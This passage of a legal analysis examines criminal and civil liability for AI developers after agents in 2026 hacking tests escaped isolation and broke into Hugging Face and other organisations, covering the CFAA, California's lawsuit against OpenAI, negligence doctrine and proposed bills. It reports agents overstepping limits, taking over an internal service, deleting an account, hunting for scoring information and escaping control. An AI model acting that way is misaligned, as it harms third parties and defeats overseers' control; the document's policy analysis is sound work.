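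On the third condition, prosecutors weigh factors including the sensitivity of the computers, the harm, the effect on the victim, the need for deterrence, and whether another jurisdiction could prosecute effectively. Several favour a case about Hugging Face. The need for deterrence is greater in "a new or expanding area of criminal activity", such as intrusions by AI agents, and California's criminal fines for hacking are too small to deter a large company. But prosecutors consider these factors only if they expect the evidence to support a conviction, so they would still need proof of intent, however strong the need for deterrence.

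A local prosecutor is also unlikely to test a new theory alone. Prosecutors planning a CFAA charge must consult the department's computer-crime section in Washington, and may have to inform the Deputy Attorney General's office before going against the section's written advice. The policy gives defendants no rights, however, so a company could not have charges dismissed because a prosecutor had ignored it. The department can also rewrite the policy at any time.

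### Whether a lab's own test is good-faith security research

Under Department of Justice policy, prosecutors should decline a case if the defendant's conduct was good-faith security research and the defendant intended it to be. The department described this as the first such instruction when it announced the policy. Leonard Bailey, the former official who would not bring a CFAA charge over the 2026 intrusions, helped develop the department's approach to such research, according to Johnson.

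Under the definition, the researcher must access the computer "solely" to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, and must work in a way designed to avoid harm. The information gained must serve mainly to improve the security or safety of the type of machine or service accessed, or of its users.

OpenAI's July test was security research in the everyday sense, since the company wanted to find out which safeguards its models needed. But the definition concerns the computer that the researcher accesses. OpenAI was entitled to attack its own practice software, so it needed no protection for that. At Hugging Face, the agents were looking for information about how the test was scored, and nobody had sent them to find flaws that Hugging Face could fix. OpenAI could point to its isolation controls as an effort to avoid harm, but it had removed several other protections and resumed testing soon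 after agents had taken over an internal service.

The exception is also hard to combine with a developer's main defence. A company that says it never meant to enter Hugging Face's servers can hardly claim that it entered them for research, and if it never meant to enter, it does not need the exception. The exception would matter if an engineer had discovered the agents on the servers and let them continue in order to see what they would do. Even then it would probably not apply, because watching an intruder does not protect the server's owner.

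A different kind of project could plausibly satisfy all three parts of the definition. Suppose a developer sends an agent to look for a known flaw in hospitals' live servers, without permission to enter them. The developer limits the agent to confirming that the flaw exists, and reports each case to the hospital concerned.

### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, more than five weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, President Trump also told the attorney general to prioritise enforcing the CFAA, the federal laws on identity and wire fraud, and other criminal laws. The instruction, in section 4 of Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers "anyone who utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization" and people who use AI during such an intrusion to commit another crime.

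"Anyone" is broad enough to include a developer, and a company that runs agents in a test is using AI. But the word "illegally" means that prosecutors must still prove every element of an offence. A president can decide which crimes prosecutors pursue first, but cannot remove the intent requirement from an Act of Congress.

The rest of the order seems aimed at criminals rather than AI companies. Section 4 is headed "Protection Against Criminal Actors", while section 3 sets up voluntary cooperation with developers and rules out mandatory licensing under that section. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the targets as "individuals" who use AI to break into computers. A group like the one that used Claude Code for espionage fits that description much better than OpenAI does.

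### The absence of public charges

No federal charge against a developer over the 2026 intrusions appears to have become public by early December. Johnson still treated charges as hypothetical in October, and news reports of California's lawsuit in November mention none. A federal criminal investigation is harder to rule out, because grand juries work in secret and the Justice Department usually does not comment on its investigations. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring a federal charge, so the deadline for the Hugging Face attack would be July 2031.

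The main reason offered for not bringing charges is that no human at these companies directed or suggested the intrusions. Elimu Kajunju, the attorney who thinks repeated incidents make a company's conduct "knowing", told Johnson that using the CFAA would be complicated but would fit its spirit. A law's spirit is a weak basis for a prosecution, because courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

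Prosecutors may also see little to gain. If Hugging Face's response cost $1.2 million, the largest fine for a felony would be twice that loss, or $2.4 million, unless OpenAI had gained more than Hugging Face lost. A conviction could hurt a company more by putting its government contracts at risk. Prosecutors sometimes use that threat to negotiate a deferred prosecution agreement, in which they suspend the charges and the company accepts outside monitoring or other reforms. Such an agreement could secure better safeguards without a trial, but a company has less reason to accept one if its lawyers think they would win.

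### California's lawsuit

California's case depends much less on what OpenAI's staff knew about the break-in. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in San Francisco on November 16, accuses the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC of endangering and misleading the public. Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws. He also says the company assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, then "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped.

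The words "or missed" would be a serious concession in a hacking case, since a person who misses a sign does not know what it means. They do little harm under the Unfair Competition Law, which LASST also used, because a practice can be "fraudulent" under that law if it is likely to deceive the public, even if nobody meant to deceive. The state also does not have to show that it lost money or property, although LASST does, as do four advocacy groups that brought a similar case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in November (Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026)).

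Bonta says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). That leaves more than 50 undisclosed. The incidents were not necessarily break-ins at other organisations, since the complaint's examples include an attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure.

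The gap between the two numbers does not prove deception either. A company that keeps quiet about an accident has not necessarily misled anyone, so the state will need to identify statements that the missing incidents made false or misleading. A promise of constant oversight is a good candidate if the incidents show that nobody was watching. OpenAI could answer that it was describing its general approach and never guaranteed that it would work every time.

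The two sides also disagree about OpenAI's cooperation. Bonta's office served a subpoena on September 30 and says it received public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that OpenAI told CNBC it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the incidents. The company said it had published a technical report and a separate independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. It complained that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major lab had found. If the case goes ahead, the state can ask the court to order OpenAI to hand over internal messages. These might show whether anyone knew about the Hugging Face intrusion while it was happening, which is the evidence that a federal prosecutor lacks.

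### Whether California relies on its anti-hacking law

Like LASST, the state could use the "unlawful" part of the Unfair Competition Law to build its case on section 502. The complaint's caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code section on public nuisance. Neither the complaint's introduction nor Smalley's and Xinhua's accounts of the suit mention section 502. The state may still rely on section 502 in the body of the complaint, because a claimant can do so without citing the statute in the caption.

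Relying on section 502 would again raise the problem of knowledge, because the state would have to prove that OpenAI knowingly accessed somebody's computer or caused the access. The introduction instead accuses OpenAI of "knowingly developing" advanced models without adequate safeguards. The state therefore has good reason to focus mainly on the claims of unfairness and deception, even if it also pleads hacking.

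### What the penalties could amount to

The state wants court orders to stop the alleged practices and remove the nuisance. It also wants restitution, any profits from the violations, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation against each defendant, which is the most the law allows.

If each of the 80 losses of control counted as one violation by each defendant, the court could award at most 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000. Counting only the 27 disclosed incidents would reduce the maximum to $135,000. Counting each of the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face would raise it to $3.5 million, which OpenAI could still easily pay.

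The deception claims could bring far larger penalties, because a court might count each misleading message, or each person who received one, as a separate violation. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million over the marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted each deceptive communication as a violation and set the penalty at $1,250 for each. If a court found that OpenAI had misled 100,000 Californians about its testing and counted each person as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $250 million for each defendant. OpenAI would reply that a statement on its website is a single violation, however many people read it.

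Hugging Face would receive none of the penalties, which go to the state and county governments. Restitution might not help it either. Smalley describes the state as seeking to restore money that people and organisations lost, but in *Korea Supply v. Lockheed Martin* (2003) the California Supreme Court limited restitution under this law to returning money or property in which the victim had an ownership interest. Hugging Face paid its repair costs to its own staff and suppliers, so OpenAI never had that money to return.

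### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as blocking a highway or polluting a river. The state argues that everyone who uses an internet-connected computer now bears the risk of OpenAI's experiments, and that the public should not have to pay to protect itself.

California's best precedent is probably *People v. ConAgra* (2017), in which a state appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes. The court required proof that the companies knew the paint was hazardous, but not that they knew which children it would poison. By the same reasoning, California could rely on what OpenAI knew about its models without showing that anyone expected an attack on Hugging Face.

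OpenAI can reasonably object that Hugging Face's right to keep intruders out of its servers is private, and that even 80 private wrongs do not amount to a public wrong. Some courts have worried that nuisance law would have no limits if they did. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, partly because it thought nuisance law was a poor fit for the sale of products. California's courts have been more receptive to nuisance claims. The state's argument is also stronger if it focuses on the continuing danger to everyone online, which an order about future tests could reduce, rather than on the past break-ins.

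### Negligence

A victim suing for negligence must prove that the defendant owed it a duty of care and breached that duty by failing to take reasonable care, that the breach caused harm, and that the law compensates for that kind of harm. The victim doesn't have to prove that anyone intended or knew about the break-in. California's bar on blaming the AI would also apply.

California generally requires people to take reasonable care not to injure others by their own conduct. A plaintiff could therefore establish a duty of care fairly easily against a company whose agents escaped from its own test. If a customer deliberately used the model to hack someone, the developer could argue that it usually has no duty to protect strangers from another person's crime.

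In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand proposed that reasonable care requires taking a precaution if it costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose live monitoring of a test would cost $50,000 and reduce the chance of a break-in from 5% to 1%, and a break-in would cost its victims $2 million. The monitoring would prevent an expected loss of 4% × $2 million = $80,000, so the company should pay for it.

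The evidence against OpenAI is much stronger on this question than on intent. Its staff had warnings in May and June, and the agents then spent more than two days attacking Hugging Face, long enough for someone watching the test to stop them. Anthropic had fewer warnings and had hired Irregular to build the environments, but it could have checked within minutes whether a test machine could reach the internet.

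OpenAI's complaint that every major lab has the same problem would carry some weight, because a company that takes its industry's usual precautions is often careful enough, but it would not be decisive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather forecasts. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owner responsible because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

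A victim can recover less if its carelessness contributed to the loss. If Hugging Face lost $1.2 million and a jury found it 20% at fault because of its weak security, it would receive $960,000.

### The rule against recovering purely financial loss

The most serious obstacle to a negligence claim is the economic loss rule. A person can usually recover for injury, property damage and the financial losses that follow from them, but not for financial loss alone. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), a leak from an underground gas storage facility drove thousands of people from their homes near Los Angeles, and local businesses lost customers. The California Supreme Court refused to let the businesses recover those losses in negligence, because it saw no sensible way to decide which of the many people who lost money could sue.

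Most losses from hacking are financial, so much depends on whether altered data or a compromised server counts as damaged property. A federal appeals court took a narrow view in *America Online v. St. Paul Mercury* (2003), an insurance dispute that followed complaints about AOL's version 5.0 software. It compared a computer with corrupted software to a lock whose combination has been changed, which is useless until its owner resets it but is not physically damaged. The court was interpreting an insurance policy, so its decision does not settle the question in negligence cases, but a developer would cite it.

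| Loss | Could the victim recover it in negligence? |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face's cost of rebuilding machines that agents had altered | Possibly, if a court treats the machines as damaged property |
| The cost of replacing the account that Claude Opus 4.7 deleted | Uncertain, for the same reason |
| The cost to the companies Gemini entered of checking that nothing had changed | Probably not |
| Sales lost by a business that could not use Hugging Face during repairs | Almost certainly not |

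The third row shows why negligence is not always the easier claim. Section 502 expressly covers the cost of checking a system, but only if the victim can prove the defendant acted knowingly. If an agent entered a company's system without harming it, the company's claim could therefore fail under section 502 because it cannot prove knowledge, and in negligence because there was no damage.

Courts make an exception when the two sides have a special relationship, such as when a builder's delays harm the business of a shop he is renovating. An escaped agent's victims are usually strangers to the developer. OpenAI, however, was a Hugging Face customer. If Hugging Face's terms covered what the agents did, it might do better to sue for breach of contract, which usually requires no proof of fault.

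### Strict liability and the Federal Trade Commission

Under strict liability, a defendant pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. The rule applies to owners of escaped tigers and companies that use explosives. Florida pleaded strict liability alongside negligence and public nuisance when it sued OpenAI in June, but that case is about ChatGPT's effects on its users (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026)).

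The victim of an escaped agent could argue for strict liability, on the grounds that running a model trained to hack, without its safeguards, is as dangerous as keeping a tiger. The law normally reserves strict liability for activities that remain highly dangerous even when people do them carefully. Hugging Face's best evidence is that OpenAI could have prevented the attack with better isolation and monitoring, which points towards negligence instead. The American Law Institute's third Restatement of Torts also limits strict liability for dangerous activities to physical harm, so the dispute over damaged property would come up again. A defective-product claim has another weakness, because OpenAI never sold the research model that did most of the damage.

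The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices without proving an intent to hack. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), the Third Circuit let it pursue a hotel group whose weak security had allowed hackers to steal guests' card details. OpenAI's agents attacked another company rather than exposing OpenAI's own customers' data, so the Commission would have to show that the attack caused or was likely to cause substantial injury to consumers. A case about misleading safety promises would be simpler. The Commission generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, although some of Johnson's interviewees suggested that it could fine developers. It would normally have to obtain an order against the company first, and could then seek penalties if the company broke it.

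## How proposed laws would change the answer

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) does not punish a company for carelessly letting an AI agent break into someone else's computer. On October 1, 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the CFAA to cover careless operators and developers. Other proposals would leave the criminal law unchanged and make it easier for victims to sue.

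### The AI Agent Accountability Act

The bill would set separate rules for operators and developers, according to a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. An operator would be liable for recklessly letting an agent cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking and did not put reasonable safeguards against it in place. Both could face criminal charges as well as civil claims.

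"Should have known" is a negligence standard, so a developer could be guilty without having noticed the danger. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes a test that is harder for prosecutors to meet. Developers would be liable only for "reckless design", and a prosecutor would have to show that the developer was aware of the risk. The article reported Hawley's plans before the announcement, so the negligence standard is probably closer to the bill.

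Under that version, the developer would only need to have known that its agent could hack, not that it would escape or attack anyone. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could hardly deny knowing this, because most of the 2026 intrusions happened while someone was testing how well their models could hack. Cases against such companies would depend almost entirely on whether their safeguards were reasonable.

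Accounts differ on whether the bill has been introduced. Hawley's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, says the senators "announced" it. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that they "have introduced" it, while *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) mentions only plans to introduce it. The bill had not become law by early December.

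In the headline of a press release, Murphy said developers must put safety first "or Face Prison Time". Only individuals can be imprisoned, and Murphy has said that executives could go to jail. There are precedents in food safety law. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse, because he had the authority to deal with them and had not. He was fined $250. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month jail sentences for two egg producers whose company had sold eggs contaminated with salmonella. Courts might not apply the same rule to hacking, so Congress should specify whether an executive is guilty when her engineers are careless.

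The bill would also let state attorneys general bring cases under the CFAA. When Congress lets them enforce a federal law, it usually does so through civil suits, as with the law on children's online privacy. It would be new for a state official to prosecute a federal crime, and defendants would certainly challenge it. But even the power to bring civil suits would be useful when a victim, such as Hugging Face, does not want to sue. The bill covers attempts and conspiracies too, but this adds little against a careless company because both require intent.

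None of the proposed laws would make OpenAI criminally liable for the July attack, because the Constitution forbids Congress to punish conduct that was not a crime at the time. Congress can create civil liability for past conduct, but the Supreme Court held in *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994) that it must state clearly that the law applies retroactively.

Congress would also have to address the sentence it added to the CFAA in 2001, which bars civil claims for the negligent design of software. A claim that a developer built an agent without reasonable safeguards is very close to a claim of negligent design. If Congress left the sentence unchanged, developers would argue that it blocked the new claims, and victims would reply that the new provision should prevail because it is later and more specific.

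### Three cases under the present and proposed tests

Suppose a developer tests a model's hacking skills on isolated practice machines. No agent has ever escaped the developer's tests, but this model finds an unknown flaw, gets onto the internet and breaks into a hospital's server. Under the current CFAA, the developer probably accessed the server and had no authorization to do so, but it is not liable because nobody intended the entry.

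Under the bill, the developer is also the operator, in the ordinary sense of the word. Its staff did not see the risk, so they were not reckless. As a developer, it knew that its model could hack, because the test measures that ability, so a court would ask about its safeguards. The developer would probably win if staff had checked the isolation of the test machines, watched the test live and stopped the agent within minutes. It would have a weaker case if nobody had checked whether the machines could reach the internet. Anthropic's incidents, which happened in environments built by a specialist contractor, fall somewhere between these two cases.

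In the second case, the developer blocks the route that the agent used and starts another test a few days later, without live monitoring. A second agent finds a different route and breaks into a bank. The CFAA still requires intent, and the first escape proves only that staff knew of a risk. Under the bill, that knowledge could be enough to make the company liable as an operator, if staff realised that other routes probably existed. The safeguards would be hard to call reasonable without live monitoring. The bill would make the most difference in this case, which resembles OpenAI's July test.

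In the third case, a consultancy asks an agent to research public spending on medicines, and the agent bypasses a government website's security to get the figures. Under current law, the consultancy and the agent's developer probably have not violated the CFAA. Under the bill, the consultancy would not be liable unless it knew the agent might do this. The developer could be liable even though it did not choose the task, run the agent or know that the customer existed.

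| Case | CFAA today | Operator under the bill | Developer under the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| First escape, which nobody foresaw | No liability, because nobody intended the entry | Probably not liable | Depends on the isolation and monitoring |
| Second escape, after warnings | Probably no liability, for the same reason | Liable if staff knew that other routes probably existed | Probably liable |
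| Customer's agent breaks in during a harmless task | Probably no liability for either company | Customer not liable unless aware of the risk | Depends on the safeguards built into the agent |

Besides lowering the required mental state, the proposed laws would make it much less important who "accessed" the computer, as the third case shows, because the developer's liability would depend on what it failed to prevent. *Amazon v. Perplexity* would therefore give a developer little protection when its agent broke into a computer. The other elements would probably stay much the same. An agent that only reads public web pages is not hacking, however careless its developer, and a victim would still need to show damage or loss.

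Extending liability to developers would also raise disputes about how to divide it. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) points out that a model maker, a cloud provider, a company that customised an agent and the user who gave it a task may all share responsibility. Dividing liability is hardest with open-weight models, whose developers are in the safest position under current law. Under the bill, a prosecutor could ask whether it was reasonable to publish a model that is good at hacking and whose safeguards users can remove. If it was not, the bill would in effect ban publishing such models. 葉 reports that more than 70 companies, including Google and Microsoft, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that they strengthen defences and make AI more transparent.

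### The Senate hearing

Before announcing the bill, Hawley wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, he asked 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack and called OpenAI's test "reckless". On September 30, the day before he and Murphy announced the bill, Hawley chaired a Senate subcommittee hearing on attacks by AI agents. Altman declined to attend. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the previous Friday and had held dozens of recent meetings with members of Congress about AI safety.

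Hawley's bill requires fault for liability. He also described a fault standard at the hearing, where he said the makers of an agent should be responsible "if you make that product in a reckless kind of way". *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that he pushed for "strict developer liability", but strict liability does not require fault.

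Paul Ohm, a law professor, told senators that hacking laws can be of limited use because they require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders. He suggested amending the CFAA so that people could sue developers and deployers when an AI agent carries out a cyberattack, LaCasse reports. Victims can already sue under the CFAA if they prove a violation, so the amendment would achieve little unless Congress also removed the need to prove that a person intended the break-in.

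Congress could write Ohm's comparison into law by treating an AI agent's acts and reasoning as those of an employee. A company would then be liable for some break-ins no matter how careful it had been. But the rule would also favour developers when their models' reasoning wrongly treats real targets as simulated.

Ohm also recommended strict liability for serious physical injury or death connected to an AI cyberattack. This would cover an agent that seriously injured or killed patients by shutting down a hospital's ventilators, but it would not have helped Hugging Face, because nobody was hurt.

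Another witness, Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security company Dragos, described an AI model that had guided an attacker into a water facility's control network and tried more than 2,800 credential attacks. Prosecutors would not need the bill to punish the attacker, who meant to break in. The bill would matter only if they also wanted to charge the model's developer.

Most Republicans on the panel were more worried about falling behind China. Joni Ernst of Iowa said that "we must continue to innovate", and Rick Scott of Florida made a similar point. The day before the hearing, President Trump had met AI executives who signed a set of safety commitments that he called "morally binding". Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said at the hearing that voluntary commitments were not enough. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) says the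 administration has also embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, and predicts conflict over who pays.

### Proposals for civil claims

A week after the hearing, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Nicholas Wu, 2026) reports that it would clarify developers' liability when their agents cause harm and make it easier for third parties to sue the developers. "Third parties" would naturally include victims like Hugging Face, which had no part in OpenAI's test. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* also describes the draft as a way for injured people to claim damages, so it differs from Hawley and Murphy's bill mainly in not carrying prison sentences.

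Hawley had already proposed a civil law, the AI LEAD Act, with Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat. It would classify AI systems as products, so that people harmed by one could bring a product liability claim, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office. The act would suit the third case above, in which a company sells an agent that breaks into a website. It would suit an escape from a test less well, because product liability usually covers things that a company has put on the market.

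The European Union has taken the product approach further. According to Axios, a new directive will make it easier from December 2026 to claim compensation for harm caused by defective commercial AI. The directive counts the destruction or corruption of data as damage, a point American negligence law has not settled. But only individuals can claim, and only for data they do not use professionally, so the directive would not help a company in Hugging Face's position either.

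### Whether carelessness should be enough

Senators at the hearing said that civil and criminal liability would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by their agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Current law partly discourages prevention, because a developer that does not monitor its agents is legally safer than one that does. A duty to adopt reasonable safeguards would reverse that incentive, because failing to monitor a dangerous test would itself be evidence against the company.

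Existing alternatives also leave gaps. Even in California, which bars companies from blaming their AI as a defence in civil cases, a victim whose only loss is the cost of an investigation could lose claims under both the state's anti-hacking law and negligence law.

These are good arguments for making careless companies pay, but weaker ones for sending careless people to prison. The senators who wrote the 1986 version of the CFAA thought hacking was a crime because the trespass was deliberate, and the bill would let prosecutors convict a developer without proving that anyone trespassed deliberately.

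American law sometimes punishes ordinary carelessness. In *United States v. Hanousek* (1999), the Ninth Circuit upheld a six-month prison sentence for a railway supervisor who was at home when a worker on his project hit an oil pipeline with a digger and polluted a river. Anyone digging near a pipeline knows what to avoid, but engineers are still working out how to contain a model that can find unknown flaws. If juries decide what "reasonable safeguards" means only after the event, engineers will not have fair warning of what is criminal. Congress could reduce this problem by listing minimum precautions for hacking tests, such as live monitoring and a check that the internet connection is closed.

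Developers could also object that the bill would discourage safety testing, because a company that feared prosecution might run fewer tests and sell models whose abilities it understood less well. The objection has some force, but the bill would require only reasonable safeguards. A court could accept that a test needs a model that does not refuse hacking tasks and still expect the company to isolate it strongly. Selling an untested model would do little to reduce the company's legal risk, because the bill also covers developers who should have known what their agents could do.

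The bill could also discourage disclosure. Anthropic found its first three incidents by searching its own records, but a company has a reason not to run such a search if the results might be evidence of a crime.

A bill that increases liability without requiring disclosure could leave the public knowing less, because developers would have more reason to conceal break-ins. Suppose a break-in would cost a developer $10 million in penalties and claims if it became known, and the victim has a 20% chance of discovering it without being told. Staying silent then has an expected cost of $2 million, while reporting the break-in costs $10 million. To make reporting cheaper, the law would need an extra penalty for concealment of more than $40 million, since 20% × ($10 million + $40 million) = $10 million. A large discount for companies that report promptly could have the same effect. Several witnesses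 at the hearing wanted more disclosure. Chris Painter of METR called for companies to publish more about incidents, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, wanted the law to make them share incident logs with outsiders.

Leonard Bailey, the former Justice Department official who would not bring a CFAA charge today, told Johnson that it is unclear whether amending the CFAA would help, because such laws are supposed to be "technology neutral". A neutral law forbids an act, whatever tool the offender uses. Suppose a student builds a self-copying program for an isolated laboratory network, and it escapes through a flaw that she carelessly overlooked. Under the bill, she might be a criminal if the program contained an AI model, but not if she had written every line herself, even though the harm to victims would be the same.

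One answer is that the CFAA treats AI and other software alike only in its wording. Its intent requirement covers most of the people responsible for break-ins with ordinary software, because somebody has usually written the break-in or chosen the target, but an AI agent can break in without anyone having done either. Congress could meet Bailey's point by covering anyone who carelessly runs software that can break into computers by itself, whether or not it uses AI. But that wording might also cover a university whose security scanner accidentally scans a neighbour's network, and critics have complained for years that the CFAA is already too broad.
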